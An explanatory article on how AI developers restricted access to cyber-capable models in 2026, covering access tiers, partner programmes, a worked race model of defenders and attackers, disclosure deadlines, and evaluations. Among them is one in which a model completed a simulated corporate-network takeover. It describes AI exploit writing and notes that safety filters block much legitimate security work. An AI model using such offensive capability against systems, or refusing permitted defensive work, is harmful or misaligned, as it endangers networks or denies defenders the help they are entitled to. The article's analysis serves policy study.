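# Effects of restricting access to powerful AI models on safety research and cyber defence

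## Ways of restricting access to an AI model

Restricted release means making an AI model available only to chosen or vetted users. In a general release, the developer offers the model to any customer through its own service, usually with safety filters. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters (its "weights") so that anyone can run and alter it.

Restricting access drew wide attention in April 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was skilled at breaking into software. OpenAI expanded a comparable scheme a week later, the US government then intervened with an order, and Google opened its own scheme in September. Most arguments about restriction concern how much time defenders gain before attackers have the same tools, and how much other people lose while they wait.

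### A software flaw from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses the flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a vulnerability in Google's Chrome browser for which an exploit was developed and then a patch.

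Web pages contain small programs written in JavaScript, which Chrome runs with a component called V8. V8 speeds up frequently used code by translating it into a faster form and leaving out safety checks that look redundant. In this case, it left out a check that it needed. When a page's code converted an undefined value into an integer, the result was an unexpectedly large number. If the page then used that number as a position in an array (a numbered list of values), V8 could treat the position as valid, skip the usual bounds check, and let the page read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. An attacker might then be able to run their own code, but only inside Chrome's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. V8 also has its own sandbox inside Chrome's, and escaping it would generally require a second flaw.

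OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model the company had trained for security work, to find both flaws. They confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google through coordinated disclosure, which means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Google fixed the bug, which now has the identifier CVE-2026-15903. A CVE record is the public entry for a disclosed vulnerability. Everyone who runs the software can use the record's standard identifier to confirm that they are discussing the same bug and to check whether they have the fix. A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can use the public record as a hint about where to look on unpatched machines.

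Defenders and attackers do the same work until the defender reports the flaw. Both have to find it and build a working exploit to be sure that it is real. Security specialists call such work dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. This is why restricting AI models for security reasons is difficult, since a developer that trains a model to be bad at attack also makes it bad at defence.

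The term zero-day has two meanings. In the narrow sense, it is a vulnerability that attackers were already using when it became public. Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), applies the term to any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, and OpenAI uses it similarly. So when Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had identified thousands of zero-days, it was counting unknown flaws. That count does not show how many of them criminals or spies had already found, and the narrow sense is more useful for discussing that.

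### Five levels of access

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) treats release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. The access arrangements used in 2026 fall at roughly five points along it.

| Level | Who decides | What an outside user can do | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | Nothing; only staff use the model | There is none to withdraw |
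| Selected partners | The developer, which picks organisations, sometimes after talks with a government | Use the model for agreed work, often with fewer filters | Yes, partner by partner |
| Vetted users in tiers | The developer, on published criteria; for some top tiers, together with a government | Whatever the tier permits | Yes, user by user |
| General release with safety classifiers | The customer decides to sign up; the developer sets the filters | Most ordinary work; filters stop or divert requests that look dangerous | Yes, even for everyone at once |
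| Open weights | The developer, once, on the day of publication | Run, study and alter the model, safeguards included | No |

OpenAI applied the first level of restriction to its Astra model in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the company delayed the model's release after safety tests showed that its hacking ability had reached the threshold OpenAI labels critical. Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but the model could still be stolen, and outside defenders cannot use it.

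At the second level, the developer seeks out users. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the Fairwind Program, which offers Google's models to "a trusted group" of cloud customers, government agencies and security firms. At the third level, users apply to a vetted-access programme, and the developer checks who they are before granting a stronger model or weaker filters. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists three tiers. Independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain free software can apply for the lowest, Defense Access. Only organisations can apply for the other two, which by default cover up to 75 and up to 25 approved people. Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees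 activity that breaks its policies.

General release depends on safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous. A harmless request that a classifier blocks is a false positive. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". Customers using generally released models can also lose access without having done anything wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for every user within days of launching them, after a White House directive.

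When a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how downloaded copies are used, and it has less control to intervene or revoke access. Solaiman and colleagues note that developers cite these as reasons for keeping weights closed. The same paper warns against assuming that people can use a model just because it is available. In early 2025, the graphics chips needed to run DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese open-weight model, cost about $256,000, not including the servers, although smaller models from the same family ran on a personal computer. Users who have the hardware get things that no hosted service promises, such as certainty that the model will be the same next month.

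A developer can offer one model at several of these levels at once. In August 2026, any customer could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with filters. Approved defenders could use it without the filters, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had retrained to refuse less. Developers therefore usually restrict access to a particular combination of model and safeguards. Comparisons between people "with access" and "without access" can mislead if they leave out which combination each group had.

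### From GPT-2 to structured access

For most of the field's history, AI researchers gave their models away. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the field, attributes this to scientific custom. Researchers publish a paper, and colleagues need the code and trained parameters to check that the system performs as described. Researchers therefore put some of the world's most advanced AI systems online for anyone to download, as a by-product of academic publishing. Conferences judged the work on scientific merit.

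OpenAI departed from the custom in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model fluent enough to make the company worry about machine-written fake news. It published a small version first, then larger and more capable ones, and released the full model that November. This staged release was meant to give people a chance to look for misuse before each new version came out. However, OpenAI controlled only its own copy. An undergraduate began reproducing GPT-2 while the largest version was still being withheld, and the model was eventually replicated. Shevlane argues that a staged release depends on coordination across the field, because holding a model back gains time only until somebody else builds the same thing. People are making almost the same argument again in 2026.

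When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model's weights private. Outside developers used the model through an API (application programming interface), sending text to OpenAI's computers and receiving text back. Shevlane later called this general approach "structured access". The developer keeps the system and controls how others interact with it, so it can watch for misuse, change the rules as it learns, and cut off particular users. GPT-3 also took so much computing power to train that few others could make their own, which helped OpenAI keep control. Shevlane calls this advantage a "compute moat".

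Access through a service then became the usual way to sell a leading model, and for several years almost anyone with a payment card could buy it. Under the 2026 restrictions, providers still sell access this way but also check who the customer is.

### Project Glasswing and its terms

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organisations could use it. Anthropic attributed the model's security ability to its skill at coding and reasoning, and judged that it surpassed "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

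As evidence, Anthropic described three finds, all already patched by the software's maintainers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws together to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. For many of the flaws not yet patched, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

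Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners. Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services sell software, devices or cloud computing; NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco make chips or network equipment; CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are security firms. The other two were a bank, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Most of the launch partners are large American technology companies, including Google, which competes directly with Anthropic in AI. Anthropic reasoned that these firms' products make up a very large part of what attackers can reach.

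Partners were to use Mythos Preview for defensive work, such as searching their own code and open-source code for flaws and testing their own systems with simulated attacks. They agreed to share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). The company also gave $2.5 million to two open-source security bodies through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, and it promised to publish a report on the lessons within 90 days. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less dangerous model.

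On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, roughly quadrupling the programme (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group added industries that the first had mostly lacked, including power, water, healthcare and communications. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start. Anthropic chose them based on how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

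### Other releases of 2026

OpenAI responded to Mythos within a week. On 14 April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with a lower threshold for helping with security tasks and some new skills, such as analysing a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI offered it to the highest tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme begun in February in which users could prove their identity with a photo of a government ID (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. But GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited number of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, so in April OpenAI's approach differed less from Glasswing in practice than in tone.

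On 9 June, Anthropic released its new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, with protections that redirected some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 went to those who already had access to Mythos Preview. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. It dealt with this by making the filters broad. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told the news site Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also be diverted (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

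AI companies introduced the tiers over the summer and autumn. On 10 August OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds specially trained models for tasks such as proving that an exploit works. Google opened Fairwind in early September. The same week, OpenAI released the delayed model as GPT-6 Astra, the first to reach "Critical", the top rating on the company's own scale of cyber ability. OpenAI limited this version to defensive uses and planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, as ITmedia NEWS reported in *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).

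On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had given vetted security teams lighter filters on its less powerful models. The combined Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, all of which include a Mythos model. Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier, Specialized Access, whose members Anthropic vets jointly with the US government, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Two days later the company added a programme for operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and a free scanning service for open-source projects.

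The sequence began again on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI's researchers had used it to build working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, and that only a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, with the rest of that tier to follow within weeks. So far, the restrictions on any given level of ability have been temporary, and have moved to the newest models. In April about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model, and by October an individual researcher could apply for access to a newer one.

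### The developers' reasons and the critics' objections

Anthropic's case for restricting access is based on its expectation in June that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, nobody can keep the capability from attackers for long, but defenders can be given a head start, meaning a period in which they have the capability and attackers do not yet. The sensible use of that period is to let defenders find and repair what vulnerabilities they can. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives the same reason for offering early access to governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Some people with no stake in the companies agreed, including Willison (2026), an independent software developer, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds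 necessary to me*.

OpenAI accepts that the danger is real but puts more weight on the user. It holds that the risk depends on the model, who is asking, and how much the company can see of what they do. On this view, the developer should verify as many defenders as possible, using objective and largely automatic checks. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This reads as a criticism of Glasswing, though OpenAI also limited its own most permissive model to a short list of users.

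The companies also have a commercial motive for restricting access. Axios pointed out that selective access lets them earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly, at a time when both companies were considering going public. The security argument may still be right, but this motive is a reason to want independent evidence for it.

Critics say that restricting access causes three harms. The first is slower defence. Around 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in June, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Those without access had to use filtered models, and Axios reported in August that the leading ones were refusing a high share of many defenders' requests. Organisations had lobbied Anthropic for access in the two months after the April launch. Axios described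 this as a new centre of power in the security industry, in which AI companies help to decide which defenders have the best tools. After the first six months, Anthropic judged that partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough (Anthropic, 2026).

The second alleged drawback is slower safety research. The vetted programmes developed around security work and require applicants to have a security purpose. An outside safety researcher (someone who studies the risks of AI models without working for their developer) may want to know whether a model deceives its users or behaves differently when it detects a test. None of Anthropic's three tiers describes such work, although in June the company named safety testers among the groups it meant to admit to Glasswing next. Researchers who are admitted may still lack the access they need. Shevlane had already distinguished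 between the scope and depth of academic access to GPT-3. A researcher who can only send questions to a hosted model cannot examine its internal workings, retrain it freely or be sure that a colleague repeating the experiment will be using the same version.

The third is slower adoption by public bodies. A ministry, hospital or water utility that wants to use a restricted model needs the developer's approval, and for Anthropic's top tier the US government takes part in the review, whatever country the applicant comes from. A generally released model needs no such approval, but the June suspension showed public buyers that a service can be withdrawn at short notice for reasons unrelated to them. An agency that takes a year to approve new software has good reason to hesitate before building on a model that its supplier, or its supplier's government, can switch off so quickly.

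## How a head start for defenders is supposed to work

The case for a head start is based on the idea that defenders and attackers are racing to find the same vulnerabilities, which already exist in the software. If defenders find one first, they can repair it before anyone exploits it, but if attackers do, they can use it until somebody notices.

### The race to find a flaw

Suppose that defenders find any given flaw at a rate of D per month and attackers at a rate of A, that the two groups search independently, and that neither rate changes over time. A rate of 0.05 means roughly a one in twenty chance of finding the flaw in any month. At every moment, the chance that defenders are about to find it and the chance that attackers are about to find it stand in the ratio D to A. Defenders therefore come first with probability

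D / (D + A).

If defenders and attackers work at equal rates, defenders win half the races. If a new AI model doubles both rates, the races end sooner, but defenders still win half. Defenders gain only if the model speeds them up more than it speeds up attackers, or if they get it earlier.

Getting it earlier splits the race into two stages. For a head start of T months, the chance that defenders find the flaw during that time, and before attackers do, is

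D / (D + A) × (1 − e^(−(D + A)T)).

The term e^(−(D + A)T) is the chance that neither side has found the flaw when the head start ends. Both sides then keep looking for any flaws that remain, at new rates.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Before the new model arrives, defenders and attackers each find a given flaw at a rate of 0.05 a month. Having the model quadruples the defenders' rate to 0.20 and doubles the attackers' rate to 0.10. Under immediate general release, everyone gets the model on the same day, and defenders find 67% of flaws first (0.20/0.30).

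Under restricted release, only selected partners have the model for the first six months, and they search only their own code. In that code the combined rate is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 a month, so the chance that a flaw is still unfound after six months is e^(−1.5), about 22%. Defenders or attackers have found the other 78%, and defenders were first for four-fifths of those, which is 62% of all the flaws. The model then goes on general release, and defenders find two-thirds of the remaining flaws first, adding another 15%. In total, defenders are first to find about 77% of the flaws in partners' code.

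Outside the partners' code, neither attackers nor defenders have the model for six months. Together they find flaws at a rate of 0.10 a month, so 55% are still unfound at the end of that period. Defenders are first to find half of the flaws discovered in those six months and two-thirds of those discovered later, or about 59% overall.

Restricted release therefore raises the share of flaws for which defenders come first by 10.4 percentage points in partners' code and lowers it by 7.5 points everywhere else. These effects cancel out when partners' code holds about 42% of the flaws (7.5/(10.4 + 7.5)). Above that share, restricted release is better for defenders than immediate general release. If partners' code held 60% of the flaws, defenders would come first for about 70% of all flaws, a modest improvement on the 67% under general release.

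A longer head start needs higher coverage to be worthwhile. With the same rates, the break-even share is about 48% for a twelve-month head start and 56% for one that never ends. Partners make most of their discoveries early, so each extra month helps them less, while everyone else still has to search for flaws without the model.

The 42% is a share of flaws, so a partner's market share or the size of its code is only a rough guide to it. Anthropic's preference for partners with widely used products should raise the share, but nobody has counted the undiscovered flaws inside and outside that group. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), people who had no say in Anthropic's choice will suffer the consequences of whatever it misses.

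### If attackers already have an equivalent tool

The example assumes that restriction keeps the model from attackers. If attackers already have something just as good, their rate is 0.10 from the start. In partners' code, defenders then come first for 67% of flaws, the same as under immediate general release. Elsewhere, the defenders' rate is 0.05 for the first six months, against 0.10 for attackers. Defenders win a third of the races that finish in that time and two-thirds of those that finish later, or about 47% in total.

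| Defenders come first for | Partners' code | All other code |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate general release | 67% | 67% |
| Six-month restriction, attackers kept out | 77% | 59% |
| Six-month restriction, attackers already equipped | 67% | 47% |

Restricting access now gives a worse result than general release unless every flaw is in partners' code, in which case the two are equal. All of the benefit in the first version came from restriction's effect on attackers, and without that effect, restriction only harms the defenders who have to wait.

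Real attackers fall between these cases. Just Security reported that at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, and that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading American models within months. A spy agency might have a comparable model while an ordinary criminal does not.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically. It compares restricted access with open-weight release, so its results do not carry over directly to a model that a developer sells with filters. Sophisticated attackers can steal a model, train a copy on its outputs, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Defenders without access often have fewer ways to get a substitute. If the attackers get one faster, restriction gives them an advantage over the excluded defenders. Opportunistic attackers have few ways to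 find a substitute, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release.

Restriction might still be right even where a hostile state already has an equivalent tool. Commey finds that restriction in that case weakens defence somewhat without reducing the state's abilities, and is justified only if the misuse it prevents among other attackers, together with the risk of rare and irreversible harm, outweighs the loss. The second version of the worked example leaves out this possibility because it gives every attacker the tool.

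Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a head start succeeds. It has the same form as the one for the six-month stage above, but here the rates are how quickly partners put protection into use and how quickly attackers obtain a substitute model. If partners deploy protection at a rate of 0.5 a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time. Making it permanent would raise that only to 11.1%, so a long period of exclusive access can provide very little protection.

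Neither rate has been measured. Commey lists six missing quantities, including the time skilled attackers need to get an adequate substitute and the time between a defender's gaining access and having working protection. Without them, the ranking of release policies depends heavily on the modeller's assumptions. When Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumed values, permanently controlled access came out best in 7.7% of them when the values varied over narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they varied over wide ones.

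### What happens after the discovery

The simple race ends when somebody finds the flaw, so it leaves out the time it takes to write a patch and the weeks or months that users take to install it. A defender who finds a flaw first can still lose to an attacker who finds it a week later and writes an exploit before the patch is ready. Leaving out these delays makes the figures in the table too favourable to defenders. The race also treats every flaw as equally serious, so a bug that crashes a video player counts as much as one that gives an attacker control of a hospital's network. Accounting for severity could favour either policy, depending on where the worst flaws are.

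*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models more of these steps. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then install it over about nine weeks. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model.

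An attacker using Claude Mythos Preview is estimated to need about 7 weeks on average to find a single flaw and write an exploit for it, while a defender using the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a tested patch. An attacker limited to Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model in the comparison, needs nearly 12 weeks. If only the defender has the newer model, the patch is therefore ready slightly before the exploit on average.

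When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses barely changed, falling from 13.8 units to 13.2. When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker still had Opus 4.6, the defender lost 9.5 units and the attack frequency was 0.26. The gap between the two sides protected the defender, and withholding the model from both doesn't create a gap either.

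For the release of Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best head start was 24 weeks. When they varied their estimates to reflect uncertainty, giving defenders some head start was better than giving none in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on which pair of successive models they compared. But the success probabilities came from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, which converted benchmark scores into weekly rates. The length of the head start also depends on an assumed penalty for delay.

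This game's biggest limitation for judging Project Glasswing is that it has only one defender, who always gets early access, so no defender is left with an older model. In the worked example, this means assuming that partners' code contains all the flaws, which is the assumption most favourable to restriction. Landolt and colleagues give good reasons to want a gap between defenders and attackers, but a developer cannot use their results to judge whether fifty partners are enough.

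### Disclosure deadlines

Economists studied a similar timing problem well before AI models could find vulnerabilities. They asked how long a flaw should stay secret after a researcher reports it to the software maker. Immediate publication helps attackers, but indefinite secrecy gives the maker little reason to hurry. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a body acting in the public interest that sets how long the flaw stays secret while it is repaired, and a software maker that responds to that deadline. The length of this period affects both how soon the patch arrives and how good it is. According to Landolt and colleagues' summary, the best deadline leaves enough time to write a patch but is short enough to put pressure on the maker.

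The industry settled on about 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, sometimes with a 30-day extension. Anthropic follows a version of this rule for individual flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) promised in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* to publish the details behind their cryptographic hashes once the disclosure process had finished, at most 90 plus 45 days after reporting each flaw.

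A head start with an AI model applies the same idea to a capability that can find many flaws, including unreported ones. But it creates a weaker incentive to fix them quickly. Under a disclosure deadline, a software maker knows when its customers will learn of a particular flaw. A partner with early access to a model has no such date, and the early-access period may end because a competitor releases something similar. Commey would tie early access to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and coverage of open-source components, which would restore some of the pressure.

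AI also weakens the assumptions behind the disclosure deadline. The deadline works best if attackers do not already know the flaw, are unlikely to rediscover it before the patch is ready, and need a long time to turn the published patch into an exploit. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's own test on 18 recent Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits without human help. A user who waits a month to install an update therefore has less protection than before, whoever found the flaw.

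*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) models a software maker, its users and a hacker, and concludes that disclosing a vulnerability can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for new ones. In that case the hacker will attack anyway, so users might as well have the update, whereas if searching is hard, the published update reveals a target that the hacker would otherwise have needed a lot of effort to find. AI makes searching easier, which strengthens the case for disclosing flaws promptly. Landolt and colleagues think it also means that the remaining way to keep defenders ahead is to control access to the model.

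### Differential access

Project Glasswing closely resembles a proposal from the year before. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write that they coined the term "differential access" in a May 2025 report, for a strategy of shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. One scheme they described was a small coalition of AI developers and organisations central to the software supply chain. Their examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which all became Glasswing partners eleven months later.

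Under the 2025 proposal, a developer should consider how capable its model is, how important each defender is, and how well that defender could use and protect the model. For less risky capabilities, the developer should promote access, possibly by publishing the weights or paying for adoption in neglected sectors. As the risk rises, it should manage access through tiers. If a model would give a minor criminal group the abilities of a state, the developer should deny access by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. In one version of this last arrangement, a government or developer runs the model itself and simulates attacks on other organisations to show them their weaknesses without giving them the model.

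Even the strictest arrangement is meant to help defenders, and the proposal warns that tight restrictions can leave them dangerously behind if a hostile state develops or steals an equivalent model. It recommends choosing software suppliers and security providers as partners because their work protects many customers at once. In the race model, a few such partners can cover a large share of the flaws.

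Versions of the idea differ in how long access should stay narrow and what else should happen in the meantime. OpenAI calls its broader, tiered approach "controlled acceleration". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner objects to treating preventing the spread of AI as the main goal, partly because it invites authoritarian controls. She prefers to make good use of "adaptation buffers". Ee and Kraprayoon describe a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, during which society can prepare.

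By June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon had become more worried about wasting the head start than about getting one. They argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that most needed it. They wanted governments to decide which defenders to help first, pay for tools that suit hospitals or water utilities, and send engineers to install them. Their example was a US health-research agency that is spending more than $40 million on automated systems to find and patch flaws in hospitals. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from IAPS, the think tank where Kraprayoon works, also notes that many defenders lack the money, expertise, incentives or trust to use AI. In the worked example, a partner that never uses its access belongs in the 59% column with the outsiders.

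Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that restricted release delays the model's other benefits and makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims.

### Are attackers short of unknown flaws?

Everything so far assumes that an attacker who finds another unknown flaw can do more damage. The security practitioner Joshua Saxe thinks this is mostly wrong. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he argues that attackers can already enter most networks when they choose to. In his experience, testers hired to break into a company nearly always succeed. If a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding attackers back, AI tools should by now have produced a visible surge in breaches, and he sees none. Some intrusions go unnoticed, but he thinks a large increase would have shown up somewhere.

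If Saxe is right, restricting access to a flaw-finding model does little to stop attackers and greatly hinders defenders. Defenders have a huge backlog of bugs, badly configured systems and exposed machines that AI agents could eventually work through. He expects the necessary tools to come from a wide range of people, including company security teams, hobbyists and graduate students, who need access to the best models to build them.

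Figures on how intrusions begin give him some support. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite a Verizon report in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, using stolen or abused credentials in 22%, and phishing in 16%. In Mandiant's investigations, exploits accounted for 33% of the cases where investigators could identify the way in. The 20% and 33% figures include flaws that were already public, so the share due to unknown flaws is smaller. Google counted 90 vulnerabilities in 2025 that attackers exploited before a fix existed. If one route is hard, attackers can often switch to an easier one.

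Even so, a fifth to a third of intrusions is a lot, and exploit prices suggest that some attackers do face a shortage. Pesoli and colleagues report that in 2024 one broker was offering $5 million to $7 million for ways of breaking into an iPhone, which buyers would be unlikely to pay for something plentiful. These prices are for complete, reliable attacks, which can require several flaws and a lot of skilled work to combine them. The evidence is consistent with raw flaws being plentiful but working exploits against well-defended targets being scarce.

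Mythos Preview also writes exploits, which weakens Saxe's conclusion. Carlini and colleagues earlier gave Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Exploit writing is a scarce skill, so restricting such a model withholds something useful from attackers even if they already have all the flaws they can use. Attackers with access to the model would still need to choose targets, deliver the exploits and avoid detection, so breaches would not necessarily rise in proportion to the number of exploits.

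The lack of a surge is also weaker evidence than it seems. Until April 2026, the AI models that attackers could use were poor at writing exploits. The first model that was very good at it was restricted, so supporters of restriction would also have predicted no surge. Saxe's observation is evidence against the fear that earlier models had already transformed attacks, but we can't infer from it what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released to the public in April.

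His argument also implies that finding some flaws first does defenders little good if attackers have more unknown flaws than they need, since the attackers will use others. Defenders would have to fix most of the exploitable flaws in a system before it became noticeably harder to break into. Saxe's case for wide access is therefore strongest for work other than finding flaws, such as correcting bad configurations and installing patches.

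Security professionals disagree about this. In Semgrep's *Mythos*, a practitioner whose company sells tools for finding flaws in code welcomes the restrictions, saying that advanced models have been giving attackers a big advantage. Carlini and colleagues agree with Saxe about the long run. Both cite fuzzing, an automated technique that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. People feared that fuzzing would help attackers, and it did, but it became more valuable to defenders. They disagree about the transition, when Carlini and colleagues think attackers could benefit first if developers release models carelessly. Saxe says he would support locking down a model if the evidence ever justified it. A sharp fall in the price of working exploits would be one sign that AI had removed a real constraint on attackers, and it might appear before any rise in reported breaches.

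## What Project Glasswing changed in its first six months

Firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview published more than twice as many vulnerabilities in their own products as they would have without it, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study by an economist at Queen Mary University of London. They repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Public records show neither attackers exploiting the extra flaws nor a fall in attacks. It is harder to say how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview itself, because other AI tools were improving at the same time.

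### What the partners reported

On 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced that it and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the standard scale. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches.

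Outsiders can check very little of this. Many of the flaws were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period, and some repairs never become public. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings in open-source software, but *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own products.

The severity ratings are another reason for caution. Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. If partners' ratings were inflated to the same degree, the partners would still have found about 6,000 serious flaws in a few weeks.

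More importantly, none of these figures separates the effect of the model from the effort that went into using it. The partners had free credits from Anthropic and assigned staff to the search. A company that increased its bug-hunting effort as much with an older model would also have found more bugs.

### What outside testers found

Tests on fixed tasks avoid this problem because every model faces the same exercise. The British government's AI Security Institute used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

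The institute had also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside the network, but the institute could not say whether well-defended systems would withstand it.

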